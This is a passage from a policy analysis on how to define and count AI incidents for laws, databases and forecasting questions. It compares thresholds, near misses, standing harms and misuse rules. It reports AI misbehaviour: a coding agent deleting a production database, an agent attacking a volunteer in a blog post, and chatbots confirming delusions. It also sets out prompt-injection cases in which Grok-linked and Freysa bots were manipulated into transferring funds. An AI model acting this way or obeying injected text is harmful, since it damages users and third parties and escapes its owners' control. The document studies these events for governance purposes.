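- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in certain ways, the only item on the list that requires no harm.

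A catastrophic risk is a risk that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

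Under SB 53, a single injury is enough to make an incident reportable if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. The law is therefore more sensitive than its two large numbers suggest, though people often describe it by them. But if thieves used stolen weights to take $900 million without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft.

Anyone who borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident should say which one, because the statute contains two. The one above governs reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The whistleblower definition, in the Labor Code, also covers weight theft that only damages property. Gomez and colleagues quote the whistleblower version when they discuss reporting, whereas *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reporting version.

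The statute is also unclear about risks that materialise only in part. Suppose an attack could easily have killed 60 people but killed only ten. On the natural reading, the catastrophic risk did not materialise, because the definition requires more than 50 victims. But a judge could argue that the risk was real and that the ten deaths resulted from it.

New York's RAISE Act will have the same threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains California's reporting definition, including the exclusion of share prices. Its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The clock can start before the developer has reached a conclusion, because the developer only needs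 to know enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

### What company policies have to cover

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that doesn't follow its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The statute doesn't require the framework to define a lesser kind of incident or to promise a log of near misses. The penalty may even discourage such promises, because the state can enforce anything a company writes into its framework. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no standard for reporting misbehaviour.

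In the EU, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to reporting incidents as part of managing systemic risk. The Code uses the Act's term "serious incident" and does not create a broader category that includes less serious ones. It adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

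Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all leave the general term "incident" undefined. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened. Without a shared definition, one company could honestly count only its serious incidents, while the other could count every occasion on which an agent left its test environment. The Commission could not then compare the two numbers without asking each company what it had counted.

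### Prices in forecasting questions and graduated rules in finance

Forecasting questions usually measure harm in money. One of Manifold's questions about 2025 defines a serious incident as one that involves a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage. Its separate category for cybersecurity incidents includes "important data deletion" in a production environment and has no minimum cost. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires over $100 million in quantifiable damage during 2026.

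Manifold's question about billion-dollar losses prices each death at $10 million, so 100 deaths alone would reach the $1 billion threshold, as would 40 deaths plus $600 million in property damage. SB 53 keeps its death and damage thresholds separate, so an event with 50 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither. Converting harms to dollars avoids that problem but requires a price for every harm that matters. Manifold's question has none for injuries, so an accident that paralysed 500 people would count only through its financial cost.

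Gomez and colleagues suggest learning from DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms. Its thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost above €100,000. Firms must generally report a failure that affects critical services when it passes two or more thresholds, so no single measure has to be extreme.

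The last column of this table applies the wording of each rule to PocketOS, ignoring which companies and years the rule covers.

| Definition | Smallest harm that counts | Status in December 2026 | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | More than ordinary friction | In use | Yes, because of the lost bookings and records |
| OECD, ordinary incident | Any harm of a listed kind | In use | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Death, a rights breach, or "serious" harm of another listed kind | Applies to the most capable general-purpose models; largely postponed for high-risk systems | Arguable |
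| California, SB 53 | One injury after weight theft or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 people or $1 billion | In force | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 | No |
| Manifold, serious incident | Death, serious injury or over $100,000 | Covers 2025 only | Unknown |
| Manifold, cybersecurity incident | Important data deleted in production | Covers 2025 only | Yes, if someone confirms that AI was the direct cause |
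| Manifold, loss of control | Over $100 million | Covers 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| Manifold, large losses | $1 billion, with each death priced at $10 million | Open | No |
| DORA | Usually two or more moderate thresholds | In force for financial firms | Probably |

The outcome is least certain under the AI Act. A rental platform is unlikely to be critical infrastructure, so the question would be whether the loss was serious harm to property. PocketOS built up its database rather than buying it, so there is no purchase price from which to calculate 5%. The loss was permanent and affected customers' businesses, which favours calling it serious, but a judge who doubts that data is property could reasonably decide otherwise.

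DORA's thresholds fit the case much better. The outage lasted more than 24 hours, and the loss of the whole production database must have affected well over 10% of users. A judge could decide on those two facts without estimating the cost.

### Numbers that miss harm and words that nobody can test

A numerical threshold may be no easier to resolve than a word like "serious" if nobody has measured the quantity. A threshold of $100,000 is precise, but we can't say whether PocketOS lost that much because the OECD's account gives no figure. We can still rule out a loss of $1 billion. A money threshold is easy to apply when most cases are nowhere near it, but one as high as $1 billion will miss nearly all moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. That breach would fall below both of California's high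 numerical thresholds.

Qualitative words can be hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer has no way to measure "serious harm to a person's health". For fundamental rights, they say, the developer would have to list every relevant legal duty, decide what breaches each one, and then work out how a breach would appear in its own data. The objection is fair, but weaker for health than for rights. The Commission's hospital test makes a qualitative word testable by tying it to an event that other people record anyway.

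Money thresholds also need a list of the losses that count. Manifold's loss-of-control question mentions, as background, a chatbot's false answer that cut a company's share value by $100 billion within hours. If falling share prices count, that answer caused a hundred times the loss needed to meet a $1 billion threshold, even if the price recovers the following week. SB 53 and Manifold's billion-dollar question exclude such losses. The loss-of-control question includes "economic harm from market disruptions" but leaves unclear whether a fall in one company's shares qualifies.

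For most purposes, a graduated rule like DORA's is the best compromise. Companies already record how long an outage lasted and how many customers it affected, so those figures will often exist when a reliable cost estimate does not. It also helps to combine a percentage with an absolute number, because the 10% threshold covers a serious failure at a small company, while a failure that affects only a small share of a huge bank's customers can still meet the 100,000-client threshold. A drafter who still wants a money threshold should specify whose estimate counts and what happens if none appears by the deadline.

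### Near harm and built-in safeguards

The AI Act and the OECD's definition of an incident both exclude near harm. The AIID includes it, unless a built-in safeguard worked as designed and stopped the event. Without this exception, every dangerous request that a chatbot refuses could count as an incident.

Deciding which safeguards count as built in is the hard part. Suppose Cursor had asked a PocketOS engineer to confirm the deletion, and the engineer had refused. This would not be near harm, because the confirmation step is a built-in safeguard. If there had been no such step, but an engineer who happened to be watching had cut off the agent's access, it would be near harm.

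Now suppose the deletion had gone through and PocketOS had restored everything within a minute from a copy at another company. The copy is outside the agent, which suggests near harm. But companies keep copies for accidents like this, so one could also call the copy a safeguard working as designed. The AIID's broad definition of an AI system makes the question harder because it can include human operators and workflows and, on the broadest reading, even the watchful engineer.

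A drafter could treat a safeguard as built in only if the developer or deployer installed it specifically to stop harmful actions by the AI system. Under that rule, the confirmation step is built in and the copy is external. The AIID's phrase "could readily have produced harm" needs a similar test, such as whether harm was more likely than not without the intervention.

Excluding near misses discards useful information. If an agent's attempts at destructive deletions rise from ten a month to 500 and a confirmation step catches them all, the incident count stays at zero even though the company now depends far more on one safeguard. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A company can log caught attempts separately without calling them incidents.

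### Triggers that need no harm

Some events are dangerous enough that waiting for harm defeats the purpose of a report. A developer may notice that someone has copied its model's weights, but it usually can't see what the thief does with them. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, and the developer may never find out whether it did.

Gomez and colleagues would drop the harm requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. They list help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

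EU product law already has a trigger of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers of digital products have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. The exploitation triggers the duty, regardless of how much damage the attackers have done so far.

The main objection is that authorities would receive too many reports. The Commission's draft guidance justifies limiting reports to serious incidents as a way to filter out information that needs no action. A trigger that doesn't require harm can be too loose, as the New York State Senate's earlier text of the state's law shows. It defined a "safety incident" to include the theft of weights, a critical failure of controls or merely the unauthorised use of a frontier model, provided that the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of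 critical harm". Judges would have had to estimate how much a stolen password, for example, raised that risk. The final law dropped this approach.

But theft of weights doesn't need the clause about increased risk, because whether someone copied the weights is a yes-or-no question that the developer is well placed to answer. A trigger that doesn't require harm can therefore be easier to resolve than one that does, as long as it names an event that the reporting company can observe. Lawmakers have made little use of such triggers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that found no duty to report near misses in either SB 53 or the AI Act, and reports the same gap in its own survey.

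### Harm to reputation, feelings, dignity and prospects

An event can do harm without injuring anyone or breaking anything. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, divides harm into *tangible* harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, and *intangible* harm, which does not. Tangible harm need not be physical, so the lost records at PocketOS count as tangible. The AIID hosts CSET's scheme as one of several ways to classify its entries, though nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

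The split lets an author count tangible and intangible harm separately instead of excluding intangible harm because it is harder to verify. It does not set a threshold for intangible harm, and the laws offer little help. SB 53 covers only deaths, injuries and property. The AI Act's list does not mention reputation, and under the Commission's draft, distress counts as harm to health only when it amounts to a serious disease or meets one of the other medical tests.

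Damage to reputation is the easiest of these harms to test for, because the attack is usually public. A coding agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, in a blog post. He might have no lost income to show, so a money threshold could easily exclude his case. A definition could instead require that an AI system published a damaging falsehood about an identifiable person and that someone acted on it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a fake video of a political candidate that leads to an official complaint. They would usually exclude an obvious parody labeled as AI-generated.

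Distress is harder because there may be no outward sign. Medical treatment, time off work or a police report would all be evidence of it. But a count based on such evidence will be too low for people who can't afford a doctor or are unwilling to complain.

Existing severity scales also handle these harms badly. Gomez and colleagues tried a five-level scale on one case of psychological harm and another of sexual deepfakes. Each case reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine harms across categories. A single fake video that humiliates someone, damages their reputation and loses them a client could be scored the same way. A DORA-style rule could treat moderate harm in two or more categories as enough to count.

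For some attacks on a person's dignity, requiring a further consequence makes little sense. If someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a colleague without her consent, she has been wronged even if she never finds out. EU law has moved in this direction. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. An incident definition can likewise list a few acts that count by themselves, so the judge doesn't have to measure the victim's suffering.

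A lost opportunity raises a causal problem as well. Imagine that a recruitment system wrongly discards one of 200 applications for a job. The applicant probably wouldn't have got the job anyway, so a definition with a but-for test would exclude her case if the harm is losing the job, but include it if the harm is losing fair consideration. A definition that counts the loss of fair consideration needs some other limit, or it will count every lost chance, even a place on a gym waitlist. It could, for example, count lost chances only in listed areas, such as work, credit, housing, education and medical care.

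## Handling harm spread thinly over many people

A definition that doesn't name its unit of counting allows different counts when harm is spread over many people. Suppose a shop's support chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 customers that they have missed the deadline for a refund, and each loses €30. One judge could count one incident because a single fault caused all the losses. Another could count 1,000 because each customer lost money separately. A third could count none because no customer lost enough to pass the harm threshold.

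### What counts as one incident

In the AIID, the answer depends on how the losses become public. If news reports describe individual customers, the first case gets an entry and the later ones are variants, the database's term for close repeats of a known incident. McGregor and colleagues proposed numbering variants so that AIID:2000.7 would be the seventh variant of incident 2000. But they define a variant as an incident in its own right, so someone could defend saying the chatbot caused one incident, by counting entries, or 1,000, by counting variants.

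Atherton and McGregor also let editors give a repeat its own entry when merging it into an earlier one would hide a different place, a different actor or a separate official response. If nobody knows which system caused one of the events, editors usually link the two entries as related instead of calling one a variant.

A coordinated campaign can be a single incident if the same people used the same tools against the same targets for one purpose. An episode within the campaign can also have an entry if it has, for example, its own victim, date or consequence. Editors should not create an entry for every post or image. The AIID has an entry for Russia's use of AI disinformation to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Having both helps people who search for either one, but anyone who adds up entries may count some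 of the harm twice.

Atherton and McGregor classify aggregate studies as issues, which don't add to the incident count, when they report a pattern without identifying particular events. The chatbot's errors would therefore be an issue if the only evidence were a study finding that it gave the wrong deadline in 0.1% of conversations. This makes the classification depend partly on whether someone, such as a journalist, has identified an affected customer.

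This rule looks stricter than the database's earlier practice. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to include harms to society even when no individual had clearly suffered. Their example was an entry alleging that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election result. An editor following the 2026 guide might well file that claim as an issue. A plot of such entries by year could then show a decline caused only by the rule change.

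Paeth and colleagues also discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. Counting the scandal as one incident gives it the same weight in a yearly total as a scratched car, while counting each family separately could make it dominate that year's total. It is also unclear when the algorithm entered the process and when the harm ended, so two judges could assign the cases to different years.

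### Joining small incidents together

Financial regulators have a rule for small failures that add up. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the detailed thresholds for DORA, a financial firm must treat recurring incidents as one major incident if:

- they happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
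- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Most firms have to check for such patterns every month. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures with a common cause can be a sign of poor risk management.

Suppose a faulty AI fraud filter takes a bank's payment service down for three hours for 40,000 of its two million customers. The outage meets the two-hour downtime threshold for critical services but not the customer threshold, which is 10% or 100,000 customers. If it meets no other threshold, the bank doesn't have to report it. Then suppose the same fault causes two more outages within six months, each affecting a different 40,000 customers. The three outages together affect 120,000 customers, so they meet both thresholds and the bank must report them as one major incident.

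If the same 40,000 people suffered all three outages, the total could be 40,000 or 120,000, depending on whether the bank counts each person once or once per outage. A drafter who borrows this rule should say which. It also helps to record both the number of incidents and the number of people affected. The refund case could then be listed as one incident with 1,000 victims, and readers could use whichever number suits their purpose.

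### A stress test on ten cases

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, describe at length the stress test that rejected the Tumbler Ridge case. They started with 27 candidate criteria and arranged eight of them in a flowchart:

1. Was an AI system a cause?
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Has one of the triggers that need no confirmed harm occurred, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights? If so, escalate immediately.
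4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them as a cluster.
5. Has harm in any single category reached at least level 4, "severe", on a five-level scale?
6. Is the harm crossing borders in a way that requires an international response?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share?

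There are three possible results. "Escalate" means the incident needs an international response, "alert" means other countries should have the information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
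| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| The coding agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard |

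Gomez and colleagues discarded the military targeting case because it was military, but their second criterion, as written, excludes no domain. Another judge who followed the written criterion would have continued down the flowchart and very probably escalated the case, since Gomez and colleagues rate its harm as the highest of the ten.

The harm was spread thinly over many people in two cases, the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbot conversations. Thousands of Grok users, acting separately, made sexual images of people without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so the deepfakes, like the chatbot conversations, escalated only when grouped together.

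Gomez and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of what happened after they grouped the deepfakes. In one passage, the combined harm passed the severity test. In another, the deepfakes and the psychological harm both stayed at level 3, and both cases escalated because the harm crossed borders. The second account is more detailed, and its reasoning is convincing. The level 4 descriptions concern tangible outcomes, so a judge has no clear way to rate a million humiliations as a 4. The scale also makes no adjustment for child victims.

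The evidence of cross-border harm was much stronger for the deepfakes, because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. For the psychological harm, Gomez and colleagues relied on the chatbots' worldwide use. The documented deaths and hospital stays came mostly from US reporting, so a judge who required a documented case in a second country might not have escalated.

Another weakness is that their grouping rule suits sudden failures better than slow ones. It joins incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, if they happen within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for a shared pattern of use and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, such as flattery. If the same flattering model contributed to two psychiatric crises four months apart, the rule would not join them, but DORA's six-month window would. A company acting alone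 can reliably spot only the shared technical causes, because it can't see what happens in its competitors' products.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every kind of AI risk, and that other assessors might make some judgment calls differently. They recommend repeating the exercise with people from several kinds of organisation. The same team wrote the criteria and applied them, so the test can expose gaps in the criteria but can't establish that independent judges would reach the same results.

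### Harm with no beginning or end

Grouping doesn't fully solve the problem of psychological harm, because the harm never stops. Gomez and colleagues call this a *standing condition*, a continuing low-level harm across a large population with no single identifiable event. They give the gradual contamination of AI training data with false information as another example.

Any rule written for events handles ongoing conditions badly. Harm from a chatbot with users in every country always crosses borders, so it always meets the sixth criterion. The authorities could leave the case escalated forever, which would soon make the escalation meaningless, or they could get used to the harm and fail to notice when it gets worse. DORA's rule doesn't help either, since it applies only when there are at least two separate incidents to combine.

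OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures relevant to standing conditions. Neither company counted people its chatbot had harmed, though the figures are easy to misread that way.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates from October of that year:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
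|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. One person can show several kinds of sign, so adding the rows together would count some people twice. Gomez and colleagues wrongly describe the first row as covering psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI reports suicidal planning separately, at twice the rate.

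A possible sign isn't a diagnosis, and OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. False positives matter a lot when a condition is rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,500, those errors would come to 0.04% of users, more than half of the 0.07%. OpenAI doesn't publish the actual error rate. Agreement among the clinicians who rated the model's replies was also only 71% to 77%.

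We also can't tell from the figures whether ChatGPT caused anything, because OpenAI gives no rate for comparable people who don't use it. And we can't convert a weekly figure into a yearly one without knowing how many people show signs repeatedly. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but about 29 million if different people did each week.

### Anthropic's figures

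*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user that his relatives are spying on him, decide for him whether he is a good person, or write all his messages to his girlfriend.

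A language model rated the severity of each kind of potential. For beliefs, "mild" includes failing to correct a minor factual error, "moderate" includes endorsing a questionable belief, and "severe" means confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information. Anthropic gives these approximate rates per conversation in its summary of the study:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
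| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The number of incidents depends heavily on the severity threshold. For actions, mild cases are more than 100 times as common as severe ones. The severe count is also sensitive to errors in rating moderate cases. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that measure counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a match. If the model wrongly rated 5% of the moderate cases of distorted beliefs as severe, those errors would make up more than a quarter of the severe total.

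A conversation with the potential for disempowerment may not have caused harm, because the user might ignore the chatbot or already know that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore also searched for *actualized* disempowerment, where the conversation contains signs that the user acted on a false belief or regretted following the chatbot's advice. They found signs of actualized belief distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no signs of actualized distortion in value judgments.

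Anthropic considers these figures a probable lower bound, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That seems right for regret, but the signs do not prove harm. A user who writes that the chatbot has opened his eyes may not have done anything differently. Anthropic therefore describes its evidence of actualized harm as reasonable but unconfirmed.

A definition that relies on complaints would miss many of these cases. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average. Those who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably, presumably because they didn't think the beliefs were false.

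Anthropic also found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a different set of conversations, those that users chose to rate. Anthropic can't say whether the cause was a change in its models, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings. The December data can't settle this either, because they cover only one week and so can't show a trend.

### Reporting an abnormal change

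Banks have a similar problem with fraud. Some fraud happens every day, so a bank sets a tolerance and acts when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for standing conditions. They call it *tolerance-based monitoring*, and it has three steps.

Companies first need to agree on categories, because nobody can compare their rates or pool their data until they measure the same thing. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Anthropic counted conversations that followed a risky pattern. Someone with psychosis who gets a careful, accurate reply belongs in OpenAI's count but not in Anthropic's count of distorted beliefs. If a chatbot invents a fact while talking to a healthy person, only Anthropic's count could include it.

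The second step is to measure continuously, on a fixed schedule and with a fixed sampling method. The results should be broken down by topic, because in Anthropic's study around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If more people started using Claude for programming, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships were as risky as before.

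The third step is to decide which changes are abnormal enough to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company checks a random sample of a million conversations each week for severe distortion of beliefs. The baseline is the average over the previous 26 weeks, 500 cases a week, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly number normally varies, is 40. The company must report if the number exceeds 620 in any week, which is three standard deviations above the baseline, or 540 for four weeks in a row.

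| Week | Cases per million | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | No |
| 2 | 565 | No |
| 3 | 550 | No |
| 4 | 570 | No |
| 5 | 575 | Yes, fourth week in a row above 540 |
| 6 | 640 | Yes, above 620 |

The second rule catches the increase a week before the first. If the company handles 100 million conversations a week, the 75 extra cases per million in week 5 amount to 7,500 extra conversations, none of which would have looked unusual by itself. The definition should also count weeks 5 and 6 as the same event, for example by treating an alarm as open until the rate has stayed below 540 for four weeks. This turns an ongoing condition into a dated event that a forecaster or regulator can count.

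The alarm level is a compromise between missing real changes and reporting random ones. If the weekly numbers vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the 620 rule will give a false alarm about once in 14 years. But if ten companies each track five categories, together they will get three or four false alarms a year.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the company instead compared each week with the average of the previous 26, and the rate rose by two cases per million every week, each week would be only 27 cases per million above the moving average, leaving random variation aside. Neither rule would apply, and after a year the rate would have risen from 500 to 604 without a report.

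Changes to the measuring system cause a similar problem. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones as its methods improve. A company that replaces its classifier could run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks and restate the baseline. Otherwise a better classifier could set off a false alarm, or a worse one could hide a real increase.

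An alarm can also go off when the AI system didn't cause the increase, since a recession or a widely reported suicide could change what people talk about with chatbots. If a company releases a new model to a random half of its users and the rate rises only in that half, the model very probably caused the increase. A definition can require a report as soon as the alarm goes off, but count the increase as an AI incident only if a comparison like this links it to the model.

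### Who sets the baseline

One objection is that companies would choose their own baselines and so decide how much harm is normal. Suppose company A has a baseline of 500 cases per million and company B has 1,500, and each must report an increase of more than 24%. Company A would have to report at 621, while company B could reach 1,860 without reporting. Company B would also have a reason to record as high a rate as possible while setting its baseline.

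Gomez and colleagues reply that companies already do this without saying so. When a company publishes a rate and carries on as before, it is in effect treating that rate as acceptable. They propose settling the categories and the monitoring before the tolerances, and probably pooling data from several developers, so that anyone could see if one company's rate was three times another's.

This reply is persuasive about transparency, but it doesn't oblige company B to improve. A regulator could add a ceiling that applies regardless of the baseline, such as 700 cases per million, which company B would exceed from the first day. The ceiling would need to vary by product type, since a companionship app will attract more vulnerable users than a coding tool. Someone would also have to decide how much of this harm is acceptable, which isn't necessary with an alarm based only on change.

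## Handling attackers, misuse and safety tests

Harm from an AI system can increase because more people misuse it, even if the system hasn't changed. A safety test that goes wrong can also cause harm. A definition should therefore include rules for whether to count events that someone intended and events that occurred while a tester was checking whether they could happen.

### Four situations

People use the word "misuse" for several situations that a drafter needs to keep apart:

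- A person uses an AI system to do harm, and the system works as its maker designed it. A scammer who clones a voice to trick someone's mother is an example.
- An attacker manipulates an AI system that belongs to somebody else, for example by getting a company's support chatbot to hand over a customer's account.
- A user talks a model out of its restrictions, and nobody gets hurt.
- A tester provokes bad behaviour to find out whether the model is capable of it.

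Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to include documented harm whether it is accidental, negligent or malicious. They offer three lenses, and one event can fit all of them. *Misuse* means someone deliberately used AI to cause harm, *failure* means the system did something harmful that it wasn't supposed to do, and *security* means an attacker exploited a weakness or an unsafe permission. The voice scam and the stolen account both count if someone was harmed or nearly harmed. By default, editors leave out both errors that stay inside testing and security demonstrations that cause no harm or near harm outside the test. These are presumptions, so a test that hurts an outsider can still count.

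Some forecasting questions exclude human misuse. Manifold's question about a loss of control in 2026 resolves to "no" if human misuse caused the damage, or if the AI system was operating as designed. That makes sense for a question about whether people can keep AI systems under control. But it is unclear how the question would resolve if an attacker made someone else's system do something its developers never intended. This is human misuse, but it also fits the question's description of loss of control, which includes operating "in ways not intended by its developers".

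Gomez and colleagues considered using intent as a criterion for escalating incidents but dropped it. Responders rarely know the intent when they first assess an event, and they don't need it to decide whether other countries should get involved. The World Health Organization's rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Excluding deliberate harm would also have removed four of the five cases the team escalated, leaving only the psychological harm from chatbots. Their reasoning is convincing for emergencies but weaker for a forecasting question or a yearly total, because the judge may have months to find out what the person intended.

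### A clause on prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker feeds an AI system text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. Manifold's question about 2025 has a category for prompt injection "in production", meaning in a system that people really use. Its author set these conditions:

- The injection must affect other users of the system in some way.
- Merely getting round the system's restrictions doesn't count.
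- Revealing the system's hidden instructions or its reasoning doesn't count.
- There must be confirmation that deliberate prompt injection caused the event.

The harm threshold is very low, since getting another user banned from a public chat room would be enough. What counts as an incident therefore depends mostly on the condition about other users, which separates attacks that have a victim from the many screenshots of chatbots saying forbidden things. A judge can apply that condition without deciding how bad the output was.

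The clause still has gaps, the most important being that it leaves out people who harm themselves. Suppose a man with an eating disorder talks a chatbot out of its safeguards, follows its diet advice and ends up in hospital. No other user is affected, so the event doesn't count, although the safeguards were there to protect people like him. The clause also leaves out victims who aren't users. An attacker might get a recruiter's AI assistant to reveal the medical details of applicants who may never have used it. And a careless company might put a customer's personal details in the hidden instructions, so that revealing the instructions does hurt the customer.

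A drafter could fix most of this by replacing "other users of the system" with "someone other than the attacker" and adding that harm to the user counts if the safeguard existed to protect users. The exclusion for hidden instructions could apply only when those instructions contain nobody else's private information.

### The trading bot

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a trading bot linked to it. In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly induced the two systems to transfer about $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, and linked funds were later "returned or converted". The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000 and treats the harm as having happened.

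The event came too late for Manifold's 2025 question, but it is a good test of the wording. The bot was in real use, and the user did much more than get round a restriction. It is less clear whether the event met the condition about other users. The tokens came from a wallet linked to Grok, which can't itself lose money, and whoever owned them may not have been a user of the trading bot in the ordinary sense. The AIID entry lists holders of the token among the harmed parties. They could have lost money if the sale lowered the price, but they may not have used either system. Most judges would probably still resolve the question yes, because the clause includes the words "in some way". The wording "someone other than the attacker" would leave less room for dispute.

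Confirmation is another problem, because a public blockchain can show that the tokens moved but not why the bot moved them. A statement from the bot's operator would be better evidence, but the clause doesn't specify whether that would be enough.

The returned funds also matter if the definition has a money threshold. Both estimates of the transfer exceed the $100,000 threshold in Manifold's category for serious incidents, but the loss remaining after the refund may not. Measuring the loss at the moment of transfer is simpler because a later refund can't change the answer.

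Even without the $100 million threshold, judges could disagree about how the loss-of-control question applies to this case. One could say that a person misused the bot, which carried out the kind of instruction it was built to accept. Another could say that its developers surely didn't intend it to give the tokens away. The AIID's lenses can't settle the disagreement, because the case fits all of them. A drafter who excludes misuse should therefore say whether the exclusion still applies when an attacker gets past a protection that should have stopped the harm.

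### Attacks that people agreed to

In November 2024, a player in an online game persuaded an AI bot called Freysa to release the $47,000 prize pool it was guarding. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) labels this an incident because the "unauthorized transfer" harmed property. But the point of the game was to manipulate the bot. The other players lost their chance at the money, but they had chosen to play. This case differs from the trading bot case because the players consented, and the OECD's definition doesn't mention consent.

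Security demonstrations cause similar confusion. In December 2025, OpenAI discussed prompt injection attacks on the AI agent in its Atlas browser and gave an example in which the agent sends a resignation email its user never wanted. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) gathers news stories about this. AIM's program labelled most of them a hazard, several an incident, and a few "complementary information", its label for updates on known matters. In one set of reasons, the program described the resignation email as a harm that had already happened, and in another as a hypothetical or a mock-up.

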